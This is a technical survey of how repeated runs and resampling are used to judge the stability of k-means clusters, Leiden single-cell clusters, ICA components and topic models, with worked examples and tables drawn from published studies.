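*How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg, 2012) shows that disagreement between restarts can reveal when $K$ is larger than the number of groups. When the groups are well separated and each has at least one starting centre, centres tend to stay in the group where they started, so the final clustering depends only on how many centres each group received. If $K$ equals the number of groups, there is only one way to give each group a centre, and all such restarts agree. If $K$ is larger, the extra centres can be placed in several ways, each leading to a different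 clustering.

They proved this for two Gaussian groups on a line, with the smaller group holding a fifth of the points. For $K = 2$, they assumed that the means are 7 standard deviations apart and that each centre starts within 2.5 standard deviations of a different mean. Each centre then stays within that distance of its mean. For $K = 3$, they assumed a separation of 14.5 standard deviations. Whichever group starts with two centres ends with two, so a starting rule that favours neither group gives each outcome about half the time.

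Suppose the two groups are the same size. Some runs split the left group in half and keep the right one whole, and the others do the reverse. For two runs that disagree, the table gives the share of all points in each pair of clusters, one from each run.

| | Left group whole | Right group, part 1 | Right group, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left group, part 1 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Left group, part 2 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
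| Right group whole | 0 | 25% | 25% |

The best relabelling matches one part of the left group with the whole left group and one part of the right group with the whole right group. These matches cover 50% of the points, so the minimal matching distance is 0.5. Two random restarts disagree half the time, so the mean instability is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, compared with zero for $K = 2$.

The result depends on a starting rule that puts a centre in every group, and picking $K$ data points at random does not reliably do this unless $K$ is very small. Bubeck and colleagues analysed a better rule. It draws more starting centres than it needs, runs one step of k-means and discards the centres that were assigned few points. It then picks one of the remaining centres at random and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. For well-separated Gaussian groups on a line, they proved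 that this rule very probably gives every group a centre when $K$ is at least the number of groups. If $K$ is smaller, some groups start without a centre, centres move between groups, and the argument no longer applies.

Bubeck and colleagues also compared restarts with resampling in simulations. They drew samples of 100 points from three kinds of data: four equal groups in two dimensions, four groups of unequal size, and ten groups in ten dimensions. On the four equal groups, restarts on fixed data and new samples with fixed starting points both identified the right $K$, and combining them brought no further gain. On the harder data sets, instability had a clear minimum near the right $K$ when the starting points were random, but not with resampling alone. They never saw resampling do better than restarts in these or many other simulations.

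All of these data sets consisted of reasonably compact groups, which k-means can represent. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, drawn from two elongated Gaussians, where random starts do not help to expose a wrong $K$. K-means separates the two Gaussians almost perfectly with $K = 2$, but cuts both through their dense middles with $K = 4$. The resampling methods tested still selected $K = 4$ or $K = 6$, whether k-means started from random points, used a careful starting rule or kept the best of several runs. The objective has one global minimum for each $K$, and even poor starting points led to it, so restarts can agree on a clustering with too many clusters.

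### Comparing losses across restarts

In the two-Gaussian example, both solutions for $K = 3$ are equally good. If each group has a standard deviation of 1, cutting it at its mean lowers its variance from 1 to $1 - 2/\pi \approx 0.36$. Either solution has a loss of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.36) \approx 0.68$$

Suppose the right group instead has a standard deviation of 2, and the means are far enough apart that the groups still do not overlap. Splitting the right group gives $\frac{1}{2}(1) + \frac{1}{2}(4 \times 0.36) \approx 1.23$, while splitting the left gives $\frac{1}{2}(0.36) + \frac{1}{2}(4) \approx 2.18$. If the extra centre is still equally likely to start in either group, half the runs stop at the worse solution. Single restarts disagree as often as before, and their instability is still 0.25.

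Keeping the best of several runs distinguishes the two cases. When the right group is wider, the best of ten runs is the worse solution only if all ten runs got stuck there, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so two batches of ten almost always agree. When the groups are equally wide, there is no better solution in the population for the extra runs to find.

However, any sample will slightly favour one of the two, so repeated batches on the same data still agree. The analyst can see the tie only by drawing new data. The table gives the mean instability for $K = 3$, excluding small shifts of the boundaries.

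| | Losses of the two solutions | Single restarts, same data | Best of ten, same data | Best of ten, new data each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal widths | 0.68 and 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Right group wider | 2.18 and 1.23 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Mourer and colleagues show the same thing for three symmetric groups and $K = 2$. They used a careful starting rule and kept the best of ten runs, but slight noise in the data still changed which two groups k-means merged.

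An analyst who sees restarts disagree should therefore compare their losses. If the losses clearly differ, keeping the best run resolves the disagreement. If they are equal, several answers are equally valid by the method's standard. More runs will not settle which of them to report, and picking the run with the lowest loss hides the disagreement.

Two solutions with equal population losses will usually have slightly different losses in a sample. With 1,000 points and equally wide groups, the difference is typically about 0.04, or 5%. To judge whether a gap is larger than sampling error would produce, the analyst can compute each point's squared distance to its nearest centre under both solutions, subtract one from the other, and compare the mean difference with its standard error. For equally wide groups, the mean difference will usually be within two standard errors of zero. With the wider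 right group, it is about 0.95 with a standard error of about 0.10, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The comparison covers only the solutions the runs found. Several runs can stop at different poor solutions with similar losses and all miss a much better one. This becomes more likely as the number of clusters grows.

Removing the disagreement does not make $K$ right. With the wider group, the best of ten runs reliably cuts a single Gaussian in two, so keeping only the best run removes a useful warning about $K$. Bubeck and colleagues expected the same effect in their simulations, but keeping the best of 50 runs barely changed their results. Mourer and colleagues, who also kept the best of many runs and used a careful starting rule, seldom saw k-means switch between local optima when $K$ was too large. How much of the warning remains evidently depends on the data and the starting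 rule. An analyst who wants to use restarts to check $K$ should therefore record the result of every run before keeping only the best.

### Too few clusters and the Stadion criterion

Disagreement between restarts is less informative when $K$ is too small. Von Luxburg ran k-means with $K = 2$ on the three groups at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). When the groups were equal in size, it nearly always merged the top two. When the top right group held 60% of the points and the others 20% each, it sometimes merged the top two and sometimes the left two. Merging the top two is still better, with a loss of about 17 compared with about 22, so the disagreement comes from the optimizer. Keeping only the best run would make $K = 2$ stable in both data sets, even though it is the wrong number of clusters.

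Mourer and colleagues designed their criterion, Stadion, to catch this. They require a clustering to be stable as a whole and also require that no cluster can itself be split in a stable way. Stadion is the difference between the two quantities:

$$\text{Stadion}(K) = \text{Stab}_B(K) - \text{Stab}_W(K)$$

The between-cluster stability $\text{Stab}_B$ is the average similarity between the clustering of the original data and clusterings of copies with added noise. Similarity is measured by the adjusted Rand index, which averages about 0 for unrelated clusterings. The within-cluster stability $\text{Stab}_W$ is computed by dividing each cluster into 2 to 10 parts, measuring how stable these divisions are, and averaging the results, with larger clusters given more weight. Both stabilities are computed for increasing amounts of noise, and the final score is either the highest or the average value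 of $\text{Stab}_B - \text{Stab}_W$.

When the data contain three groups, $K = 2$ gives a high $\text{Stab}_B$, but it merges two groups into a cluster that splits stably back into them, so $\text{Stab}_W$ is also high. With $K = 4$, a boundary cuts through a group and $\text{Stab}_B$ falls. Only $K = 3$ gives a large difference between $\text{Stab}_B$ and $\text{Stab}_W$. Unlike most criteria, Stadion can also return $K = 1$, and did so on all five artificial data sets without clusters that Mourer and colleagues tried.

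They tested it on 73 artificial data sets and 7 real ones. The table shows selected results for k-means. The rank is based on how close each method's chosen clustering came to the true groups, and lower is better. The two resampling methods are older stability rules. One splits the data in half and transfers labels between the halves, and the other compares overlapping subsamples. The Wemmert–Gancarski and silhouette indices use distances within and between clusters instead of stability.

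| Method | Average rank, artificial data | Right $K$, artificial (of 73) | Right $K$, real (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadion (highest value) | 6.02 | 50 | 5 |
| True $K$ | 6.47 | 73 | 7 |
| Wemmert–Gancarski index | 6.62 | 53 | 5 |
| Silhouette index | 7.51 | 46 | 4 |
| Split-half resampling | 7.93 | 45 | 3 |
| Overlapping subsamples | 10.99 | 20 | 1 |

Stadion did clearly better than the older stability rules, but its lead over the best distance-based index was small, and that index found the right $K$ slightly more often on the artificial data. A faster version of Stadion, which assigns the noisy points to the original centres instead of clustering them again, found the right $K$ on 56 artificial data sets but only 3 real ones.

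The true $K$ ranks below Stadion because k-means does not always find the true groups even when $K$ is right. One data set has a large group and three small ones, and k-means with $K = 4$ splits the large group instead of separating two of the small ones. The $K = 4$ clustering has an adjusted Rand index of 0.58 with the true groups, compared with 0.92 for $K = 3$. Both resampling methods chose 4, while Stadion chose 3, which is the better choice for an analyst who wants to interpret the clusters.

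The benchmark does not test whether instability is a sign that k-means is the wrong method. Mourer and colleagues selected artificial data that the algorithms could cluster well, and preprocessed most of the real data until the labelled classes formed clusters. Von Luxburg expects stability to break down when groups are long or oddly shaped. She also limits the theory to cases where the true number of clusters is around 10 rather than 100 and $K$ is similar, which excludes SAE dictionaries with thousands of features.

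### Cell types in single-cell data

Biologists use restarts to check clusterings of single-cell data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. Clusters of similar cells serve as candidate cell types. The widely used Leiden algorithm links each cell to similar ones and looks for densely linked groups. It visits the cells in random order, so the result can depend on the random seed. The user controls the number of clusters indirectly, through a resolution setting.

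Researchers in South Korea developed a tool called scICE to measure this dependence. AlphaGalileo's 2025 press release, *Scientists Tackle Single-Cell Data’s “Reliability Crisis” with New Tool ‘scICE’*, reports that about two thirds of analyses across 48 real and simulated data sets were unstable. According to *scICER* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which reimplements the tool, scICE runs Leiden repeatedly on the same graph and calculates the average similarity between runs, based on which other cells share each cell's cluster. The inconsistency coefficient is 1 divided by this average. The tool accepts a number of clusters if the coefficient is at most 1.005, which requires an average similarity of at least 0.995.

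Yu and colleagues tried 2 to 20 clusters on the same 48 data sets and identified, for each data set, the number of clusters whose result was closest to the reference cell types. This number passed the stability test in 44 data sets with their version and in 41 with the original, so the test rejected the best available answer in four to seven cases. The two versions accepted exactly the same numbers of clusters in only 23 data sets, so exactly which numbers pass is not very reproducible.

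Some stable clusterings were too coarse. In one data set the tool found six stable clusters, but one of them contained several kinds of T cell. Rerunning the tool on that cluster alone split it into two stable parts, for a total of seven clusters. In another data set, the same procedure raised the total from ten to twelve. Stadion's within-cluster term is designed to detect this kind of hidden division. In a pancreas data set, a stable solution with nine clusters matched the annotated cell types well overall but did not cleanly separate the types that made up less than 1% of the cells. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend using stability to narrow the range of cluster numbers and biological evidence to choose among them.

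The prediction that too many clusters cause disagreement also holds for single-cell chromatin data, where the algorithm is Leiden rather than k-means. *Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis* (2024) compared five seeds per setting. In simple data sets, a higher resolution tended to increase disagreement because it split true groups at random. The inconsistency coefficient ignores the objective that Leiden optimizes, so a high value could mean either that different splits score equally well or that some runs stopped too early.

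Restarts can also show which cells have uncertain labels. *Mapping Gene Expression to an Interpretable Semantic Space* (2026) ran 1,000 seeds per setting on 121,894 lung cells. At the chosen setting, 983 runs produced six clusters. The study matched the clusters across these runs, gave each cell the label it received most often, and recorded the share of runs that agreed with that label. This share can be low for a cell on the border between two clusters even if the clustering as a whole is stable.

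Changing only the seed may miss a larger source of variation, though. *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* compared two widely used packages, Seurat and Scanpy, with matched settings and identical input to the clustering step. The adjusted Rand index, which is lower when clusterings agree less, was 0.96 between different seeds and 0.85 between the two packages' versions of the same clustering algorithm.

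## Reliability of single components in independent component analysis

ICA researchers have developed stability scores for single components because the same data can determine some components exactly and leave others completely undetermined. In clustering, a stability score usually describes all the clusters together.

### Gaussian sources

ICA programs usually begin by whitening the data, which means rotating and rescaling the recordings until they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. After that, only a rotation separates the data from the sources. With two sources $s_1$ and $s_2$, every candidate component has the form $y = s_1 \cos\theta + s_2 \sin\theta$, and the program looks for the angle $\theta$ at which $y$ is least Gaussian. One common measure is the excess kurtosis $\kappa$, which is 0 for a Gaussian and positive for distributions with heavy tails. For independent sources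 with a variance of 1,

$$\kappa(y) = \kappa_1 \cos^4\theta + \kappa_2 \sin^4\theta$$

The table gives $\kappa(y)$ at three angles. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, with $\kappa = 3$.

| Sources | $\theta = 0°$ (first source) | 45° (equal mixture) | 90° (second source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace and Laplace | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Laplace and Gaussian | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gaussian and Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

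Two Laplace sources each have their own peak. With one Laplace and one Gaussian source, there is a single peak at the Laplace source, and the Gaussian one must be the direction perpendicular to it. With two Gaussian sources, the kurtosis is the same at every angle. Another measure would not help, because the joint density of the two sources,

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2},$$

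depends only on the distance from the origin, which no rotation changes. This is why ICA fails on Gaussian signals, and more data would not help.

A data set with one Laplace source and two Gaussian sources combines these cases. The Laplace source still has its own peak, while the Gaussian pair can rotate freely in the plane perpendicular to it. *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection* (Pendse, Borsook and Becerra, 2011) gives the general result that the columns of the mixing matrix $A$ belonging to non-Gaussian sources remain identifiable, up to order and scale, even if there are several Gaussian sources. ICA can therefore apply to only part of a data set.

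This limit holds for methods that ignore the order of the samples. Akkalkotkar and Brown (2017), in *An algorithm for separation of mixed sparse and Gaussian sources*, point out that algorithms that use that order, such as SOBI and AMUSE, should be able to separate Gaussian signals if their power spectra differ.

Restarts sometimes agree about the Gaussian pair, even though one would expect them to disagree. Kurtosis is equal in all directions only in the population. In a sample of 5,000 points, the measured kurtosis in any one direction typically differs from zero by about 0.07, so some direction has the highest value by chance. A good optimizer can return to that direction from every starting point.

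### How Icasso scores a component

Himberg and Hyvärinen designed their software, Icasso, to show which components of an ICA solution are reliable. They note that picking the run with the best objective value would not show this, because that value measures the set of components as a whole.

Icasso runs FastICA, a widely used ICA program, $M$ times. If each run returns $n$ components, this produces a pool of $K = Mn$ estimates. Each estimate is a row of some run's matrix $W$, and Icasso stacks all these rows into one tall matrix $\hat{W}$. The correlations between the estimated signals are then the entries $r_{ij}$ of

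$$R = \hat{W} \Sigma \hat{W}^T$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the recordings. Icasso uses the absolute values $\sigma_{ij} = |r_{ij}|$ as similarities, so a signal and its mirror image count as the same component.

Icasso then clusters the pool. It starts with every estimate in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average similarity between their members, a rule called average linkage. The user decides how many clusters to keep. Himberg and Hyvärinen suggest first trying as many as the data have dimensions.

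Each cluster then receives a quality index, which is the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity to all estimates outside it. For a cluster $C$ that holds $m$ of the $K$ estimates, it is

$$I_q = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i \in C} \sum_{j \in C} \sigma_{ij} - \frac{1}{m(K-m)} \sum_{i \in C} \sum_{j \notin C} \sigma_{ij}$$

Suppose a cluster has one estimate from each of 15 runs. If the estimates correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.05 with estimates outside the cluster, $I_q$ is 0.90. If the correlations are 0.6 and 0.2, $I_q$ is 0.43. The first sum includes each estimate's similarity to itself, so a component that appeared in only one run would have an average within-cluster similarity of 1. The analyst should also check that a cluster has about as many members as there were runs.

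Finally, Icasso can represent each cluster by its centrotype. *Icasso algorithm*, in the documentation of the Python version stabilized-ica, defines the centrotype as the member with the highest total similarity to the other members. Himberg and Hyvärinen consider it a more reliable estimate than the component from any single run.

Himberg and Hyvärinen distinguish algorithmic reliability, which restarts test, from statistical reliability, which bootstrap samples test. The Gaussian pair shows why an analyst needs to check both. When all runs use the same data, they may all find the same chance peak, and their estimates then form a tight cluster with a high $I_q$. Each bootstrap sample moves the peak, so the estimates should spread out.

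### A reliable component without an explanation

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried Icasso on the two-minute magnetic recording of a person's brain. They used principal component analysis to reduce the 122 channels to 20 dimensions, which removes noise and makes overfitting less likely. They ran Icasso five times in each of three settings: random starts with kurtosis as the contrast function, random starts with a different contrast function, and random starts combined with bootstrapping. Each time, Icasso ran FastICA 15 times and pooled the resulting 300 estimates.

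Himberg and Hyvärinen report one analysis from the first setting in detail. When they ranked the 20 clusters by $I_q$, the index dropped noticeably after the first eleven. Most of the top-ranked clusters were known disturbances. Clusters 1 and 2 were eye movements, 3 was the heartbeat, 5 and 6 were muscle activity from biting, and 7 was the digital watch. They could not explain cluster 4 or clusters 8 to 11.

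Cluster 4 is the most interesting of these because it was so reliable. The same four components ranked in the top four in every repetition, and only the first two occasionally swapped places. Cluster 4 also stayed well estimated under the other contrast function and under bootstrapping, so it is unlikely to be a product of one starting point, one contrast function or a few unusual moments in the recording. It could still be a brain rhythm, an unidentified disturbance, or a mixture of sources that ICA combines in the same way every time because the real signals violate its assumptions. All the runs also used the same 20 dimensions, so comparing them could not reveal an error from the earlier dimension reduction.

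The biting components show that a real source can also be hard to estimate. Their cause was known, but they became less reliable in the repetitions, especially with the second contrast function. Ranking components only by $I_q$ would have placed the unexplained signal above them. Himberg and Hyvärinen identified the known sources from earlier studies of the recording, not from the index.

The index also doesn't determine how many components are reliable. Himberg and Hyvärinen tried several standard measures for choosing the number of clusters, and in the reported analysis these indicated 9, 12 and 21 clusters. Two others indicated 2 at every setting. Himberg and Hyvärinen left the decision to the user.

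### RAICAR and repeatable Gaussian components

An Icasso cluster can contain two estimates from one run and none from another. RAICAR (Ranking and Averaging Independent Component Analysis by Reproducibility) instead builds groups with exactly one component from each run. It finds the most similar pair of components from any two different runs, adds the best match from every other run, removes the group and repeats. A group's reproducibility is the average absolute correlation over all $M(M-1)/2$ pairs of its members, where $M$ is the number of runs.

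Researchers use a component's reproducibility across repeated runs to decide whether to report it. *The human vestibular cortex*, a study of the brain areas involved in balance, repeated ICA 30 times and used RAICAR's default correlation cut-off of 0.5 to identify reproducible components. Pendse and colleagues object that such cut-offs are arbitrary. Reproducibility is much higher when the runs share one data set than when each run uses a different person's data, so one cut-off cannot suit both.

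RAICAR-N replaces the cut-off with a null baseline. It pools the components of all runs, randomly assigns them to artificial runs and repeats the matching. Many such shuffles show how reproducible a group tends to be when the match between runs is random. A component's p-value is the share of these null reproducibility values that are at least as high as its own reproducibility.

Pendse and colleagues applied the test to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data from 23 people at rest. fMRI tracks activity across the brain through changes in blood oxygen. With one ICA run per person, four well-known brain networks passed at the 5% level and two others narrowly missed it. With 50 runs on random groups of five people, eight well-known networks and six less familiar ones passed. Part of the increase may come from overlap between the groups, since two groups of five drawn from the same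 23 people share about one member on average.

A component with a low p-value from restarts can still be Gaussian, as an experiment by Akkalkotkar and Brown shows. They mixed two non-Gaussian sources with three Gaussian ones, took samples of 5,000 to 500,000 points, and ran RAICAR on each. The non-Gaussian sources were usually perfectly reproducible, even in fairly small samples. The reproducibility of the Gaussian sources varied from sample to sample and was sometimes extremely high. Akkalkotkar and Brown conclude that reproducibility alone cannot distinguish Gaussian from non-Gaussian sources.

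Their solution is to run RAICAR on the full data and on many random halves, and to record how much each component's reproducibility changes. In one test they mixed two non-Gaussian and three Gaussian sources into ten recordings and extracted ten components, five more than there were sources. The results fell into three groups:

| Component | Reproducibility | Change between random halves |
|---|---|---|
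| Non-Gaussian source | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Gaussian source | Often high | Large |
| Surplus component | Very low | Small |

Restarts therefore revealed the surplus components, much as they reveal surplus clusters in k-means, but Akkalkotkar and Brown needed new subsamples to identify the Gaussian ones. They found the same pattern when the non-Gaussian sources were seven-second clips from audiobooks. These were still artificial mixtures with purely Gaussian noise sources, and Akkalkotkar and Brown expect real components in larger brain data sets to be less reproducible.

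### Repeatable algorithms can disagree with each other

Wei, Bao and Fan (2022), in *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, used Icasso to compare four algorithms that begin from random starting points. One data set came from a patient who received electrical stimulation of the lower back, and the other from a healthy man who moved his foot or imagined moving it. They extracted 12 components from the first and 8 from the second, and repeated each analysis with 10 to 100 runs, in steps of 10.

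The table gives the highest median $I_q$ for each algorithm. An incomplete cluster has more or fewer members than there were runs. The last column compares each algorithm's components with those from Infomax on the stimulation data.

| Algorithm | Median $I_q$, stimulation | Median $I_q$, movement | Incomplete clusters (of 200) | Median correlation with Infomax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0 | – |
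| FastICA | 0.952 | 0.990 | 27 | 0.997 |
| EVD | 0.967 | 0.924 | 4 | 0.518 |
| COMBI | 0.919 | 0.976 | 61 | 0.991 |

Infomax was the most repeatable algorithm, although its lead over FastICA in $I_q$ was not statistically significant in either data set. Ten runs were enough, because adding more did not significantly change $I_q$ for any algorithm. The data came from only two people, so Wei and colleagues caution that the ranking may not hold for other data.

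On the stimulation data, EVD had a higher $I_q$ than FastICA and almost no incomplete clusters, but its components had little in common with those from Infomax. FastICA was less repeatable but found nearly the same components as Infomax.

Wei and colleagues also tested five algorithms that have no random start and always return the same answer, so any restart test would give them a perfect score. On the stimulation data, however, their median correlations with Infomax ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, so they cannot all have found the same components. The comparison doesn't show which was right, because nobody knows the true sources, and Wei and colleagues chose Infomax as the reference for its repeatability and its record in earlier studies.

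*Cross-ISI for Consistent Run Selection*, a web page from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, warns against choosing an algorithm because it gives the same solution on every run. It explains that such algorithms most often return suboptimal solutions, while more flexible ones vary more because their objectives are harder to optimize.

### Choosing a run and a number of components

Icasso's centrotypes can come from different runs. An analyst who wants one complete solution has to choose a run instead, and one way to do this is cross-ISI, a measure from *Consistent run selection for independent component analysis*. ISI stands for inter-symbol interference. To compare runs $i$ and $j$, the analyst calculates $P = W_j W_i^{-1}$, which converts the components of run $i$ into those of run $j$. If the runs agree up to order, sign and scale, every row and column of $P$ has exactly one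 non-zero entry. Cross-ISI measures how far $P$ is from this pattern:

$$\frac{1}{2N(N-1)} \left[ \sum_{a=1}^{N} \left( \sum_{b=1}^{N} \frac{|P_{ab}|}{\max_c |P_{ac}|} - 1 \right) + \sum_{b=1}^{N} \left( \sum_{a=1}^{N} \frac{|P_{ab}|}{\max_c |P_{cb}|} - 1 \right) \right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of components. Suppose there are two, and each run's components are almost the same as the other's, with small contributions of 0.2 and 0.1 from the wrong source:

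$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows contribute 0.2 + 0.1 and the columns 0.1 + 0.2, so cross-ISI is 0.6/4 = 0.15. If one run's components are instead a 45-degree rotation of the other's, all entries of $P$ are equally large and cross-ISI reaches its maximum of 1. The analyst averages each run's values over all the other runs and keeps the run with the lowest average. According to UMBC, this procedure is faster than methods based on Icasso or on aligning the components, and it selects the same run or a better one.

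The most consistent run may not be the most accurate. Suppose 40 of 50 runs stop at the same poor local optimum, the other ten find a better one, and cross-ISI is 0.4 between the two solutions and 0 within each. Each poor run then has an average cross-ISI of about 0.08 with the other runs, and each good run about 0.33, so the rule of choosing the lowest average picks a poor run. Comparing objective values would reveal the problem, as it does in k-means.

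A similar conflict arises over the number of components. According to the stabilized-ica documentation, too few components can fuse several sources, while too many can split one source into noisy parts. For gene-expression data, the documentation describes ranking the components by $I_q$ for each possible number and finding the point where many unstable ones begin to appear. Choosing the number with the highest overall stability would favour small models, which may leave sources fused.

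In *Reproducibility in Joint Blind Source Separation*, Laport, Vu and colleagues tested how the number of components affects the results of ICA on resting fMRI data from 98 people, half of whom had schizophrenia. They used an extension of ICA that analyses all the people jointly, guided by templates of 53 known brain networks, and did 50 runs for each number of components they tried, between 60 and 131. With more components, the runs agreed less, but the components within a run were more independent of each other, which is the aim of the method. The runs were most consistent at 60 components, but the best balance between consistency and independence was at 90 to 100.

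Laport and colleagues found clearer brain maps with 100 components than with 60. They also compared the components' ratio of slow to fast activity, which tends to be higher for brain activity than for breathing and heartbeat. The average ratio was 4.00 with 100 components and 3.74 with 60, but this is weak evidence for the larger model because the ratio varied widely between components (standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.0).

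### Tests between people

If ICA finds the same component separately in two people, neither a shared starting point nor a chance feature of one sample can explain the match. *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) turns this idea into a significance test. The method runs ICA on each person's data and groups the components that resemble each other more than expected by chance. Hyvärinen's software reports each group as a row of numbers. With four people, the row [5, 3, 4, 0] means that the first person's fifth component matches the second person's third and the third person's fourth, while the fourth person has no match.

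Their null hypothesis is that different people's components are unrelated and that ICA returned a random rotation of the whitened data. This is exactly how ICA fails on Gaussian sources. An earlier test by Hyvärinen compared the columns of the mixing matrix, for which theory gives the distribution of chance similarities. In $n$ dimensions, the squared similarity follows a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-1)/2$, so its average is $1/n$. The 2013 test compares the components themselves, which in fMRI are maps of the brain. Neighbouring points in a map have similar values, so two unrelated maps can resemble each other more than two lists of independent numbers would. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar therefore replace $n$ with an effective dimension that they estimate from the data:

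$$\tilde{n} = \frac{1}{\text{average of } \gamma^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation between two components from different people, and the average covers all such pairs. Random rotations would not change the sum of the squared correlations, so the test needs no simulations. If $\tilde{n}$ is 200, the typical correlation between unrelated maps is about $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07. Real matches raise the average and lower $\tilde{n}$, which makes the test somewhat stricter.

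The test also has to correct for the number of comparisons. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar analysed resting fMRI data from 10 people, with 48 components each. Finding each component's best match across all 45 pairs of people takes 2,160 tests, so keeping the chance of any false group at 5% requires a p-value below about 0.00002. In simulations, the actual error rate was usually close to or below the chosen one, but it rose from the intended 10% to 15% when the noise had heavy tails.

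With the stricter of two grouping rules, 149 of the 480 components (31%) fell into 36 groups, some of which resembled known motor and auditory networks. Few components recurred in more than half of the people. The share of components with a match rose to 49% when the number of components per person was set to 75.

A component that fails this test may still be real. Because brains differ, a network that forms one component in one person can be split in two in another. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar also suggest that each ICA run returns only some of the components it could have found, so with a single run per person, a network that two people share may be found in only one of them. Running ICA several times per person before comparing people would help distinguish these explanations.

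Passing the test also does not show that a component reflects brain activity. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar found that artifacts sometimes form consistent groups too, and their test does not favour brain networks over artifacts. Heartbeats and eye movements occur in everyone, so components that capture them can recur from person to person as consistently as a brain network does.

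## Repeatable topics and correct topics

Social scientists who study large collections of text traditionally have several people sort the same documents into categories, then check that those people agree. A topic model sorts the documents with far less labor, but analysts often run it once and treat the result as definitive. In *TopicCheck*, Chuang, Roberts and colleagues argued that topic models need a similar check and that rerunning the model can provide one.

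### Topics that come and go

TopicCheck aligns the topics from many runs. It starts with every topic in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. It skips a merge if the new group would hold two topics from the same run, or if the similarity is below a threshold the user sets. The result is a table with a column for each run and a row for each group. An empty cell means that the run has no topic in that group.

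Chuang and colleagues compared 50 runs of a structural topic model, an extension of LDA that can use information about each document. All the runs used the same settings and the same 13,250 texts from political blogs. Topics about Barack Obama and John McCain appeared in all 50 runs, and a topic about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan appeared in 49. Topics about the economy were less consistent. Half the runs had one broad topic about it, while the others had a topic about taxes, a topic about the financial crisis, or both. No run had all three, which suggests that the algorithm ended in one of two local optima.

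*Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (Belford, Mac Namee and Greene, 2017) measured how much topics varied between runs on ten collections of documents that people had already categorized. One collection held 11,527 *New York Times* articles from 2003. Over 100 runs of LDA with seven topics on these articles, the top-ten word lists of matched topics had an average Jaccard index of 0.53, or about seven shared words out of ten. The sport topic included "yankees" and "mets" in one run and "giants" and "jets" in another. Belford and colleagues also assigned each article to its main topic, and no two runs grouped the articles identically.

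Averages like these hide differences between topics. Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018), in *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, therefore scored each topic separately, much as Icasso does for ICA components. They ran LDA 20 times, with 20 topics per run, on 271,236 notes in which programmers described changes to the Firefox browser. They sorted the 400 resulting topics into 20 clusters and calculated the average rank-biased overlap within each.

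The most stable cluster scored 0.948. Its topics were about undoing earlier changes, and all began with the words "backed", "changeset", "tree", "closed" and "backout", probably because programmers describe this in a set phrase. The least stable cluster scored 0.335, and its top words included "update", "add", "changes" and "support", which could describe almost any change to a program. The method did not require each cluster to contain exactly one topic from each run, so some runs contributed several topics to a cluster and others may have contributed none.

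### Stability from a fixed start

Belford and colleagues looked for ways to make topics more stable using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), an alternative to LDA. NMF approximates the table of word weights in each document as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One gives the weight of each topic in each document, and the other the weight of each word in each topic. The usual algorithm starts with random numbers in both tables and improves them step by step.

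One remedy is to calculate the starting tables from the data. Another, the K-fold ensemble, combines this start with resampling. It splits the documents into ten parts, leaves out one part at a time and fits a model to the rest. Ten rounds with different splits produce 100 models, and a final factorization combines their topics.

Both remedies made runs agree almost perfectly on most collections, but their effect on accuracy varied. The table compares two collections. Agreement is how similar the document groupings from different runs are to each other, and accuracy is how similar those groupings are to the human categories. Both are normalized mutual information scores, which are 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones.

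| Method | Agreement, BBC sport | Accuracy, BBC sport | Agreement, *New York Times* 1999 | Accuracy, *New York Times* 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| NMF, random start | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| NMF, calculated start | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| K-fold ensemble | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

On the BBC articles, the more stable methods were also more accurate. On the *New York Times* articles, the only method with perfect agreement was the least accurate, and LDA was the most accurate despite its poor agreement. Across all ten collections, the methods differed significantly in stability but not in accuracy (p = 0.118). But the human categories are only one reasonable way to sort the articles, so low accuracy does not prove that the topics were wrong.

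Belford and colleagues use the term "redundant stability" for agreement that occurs because an algorithm keeps returning to one solution, however poor. Hosseiny Marani and Baumer describe another source of uninformative agreement. If all the topics in a model share most of their top words, any topic from one run will resemble any topic from another. The model then looks stable because its topics are too general to tell apart.

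### How LDAPrototype chooses a run

An analyst can run LDA many times and keep the most typical run instead of changing the algorithm. Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, proposed a method for this that later became the LDAPrototype software.

The analyst first fits many models, typically 100, with the same settings and different seeds. The method then compares two topics by calculating a Jaccard index over their most frequent words. By default, it includes every word that makes up more than 1 in 500 of the words assigned to a topic. In a collection of *USA Today* articles, this kept about 100 words per topic.

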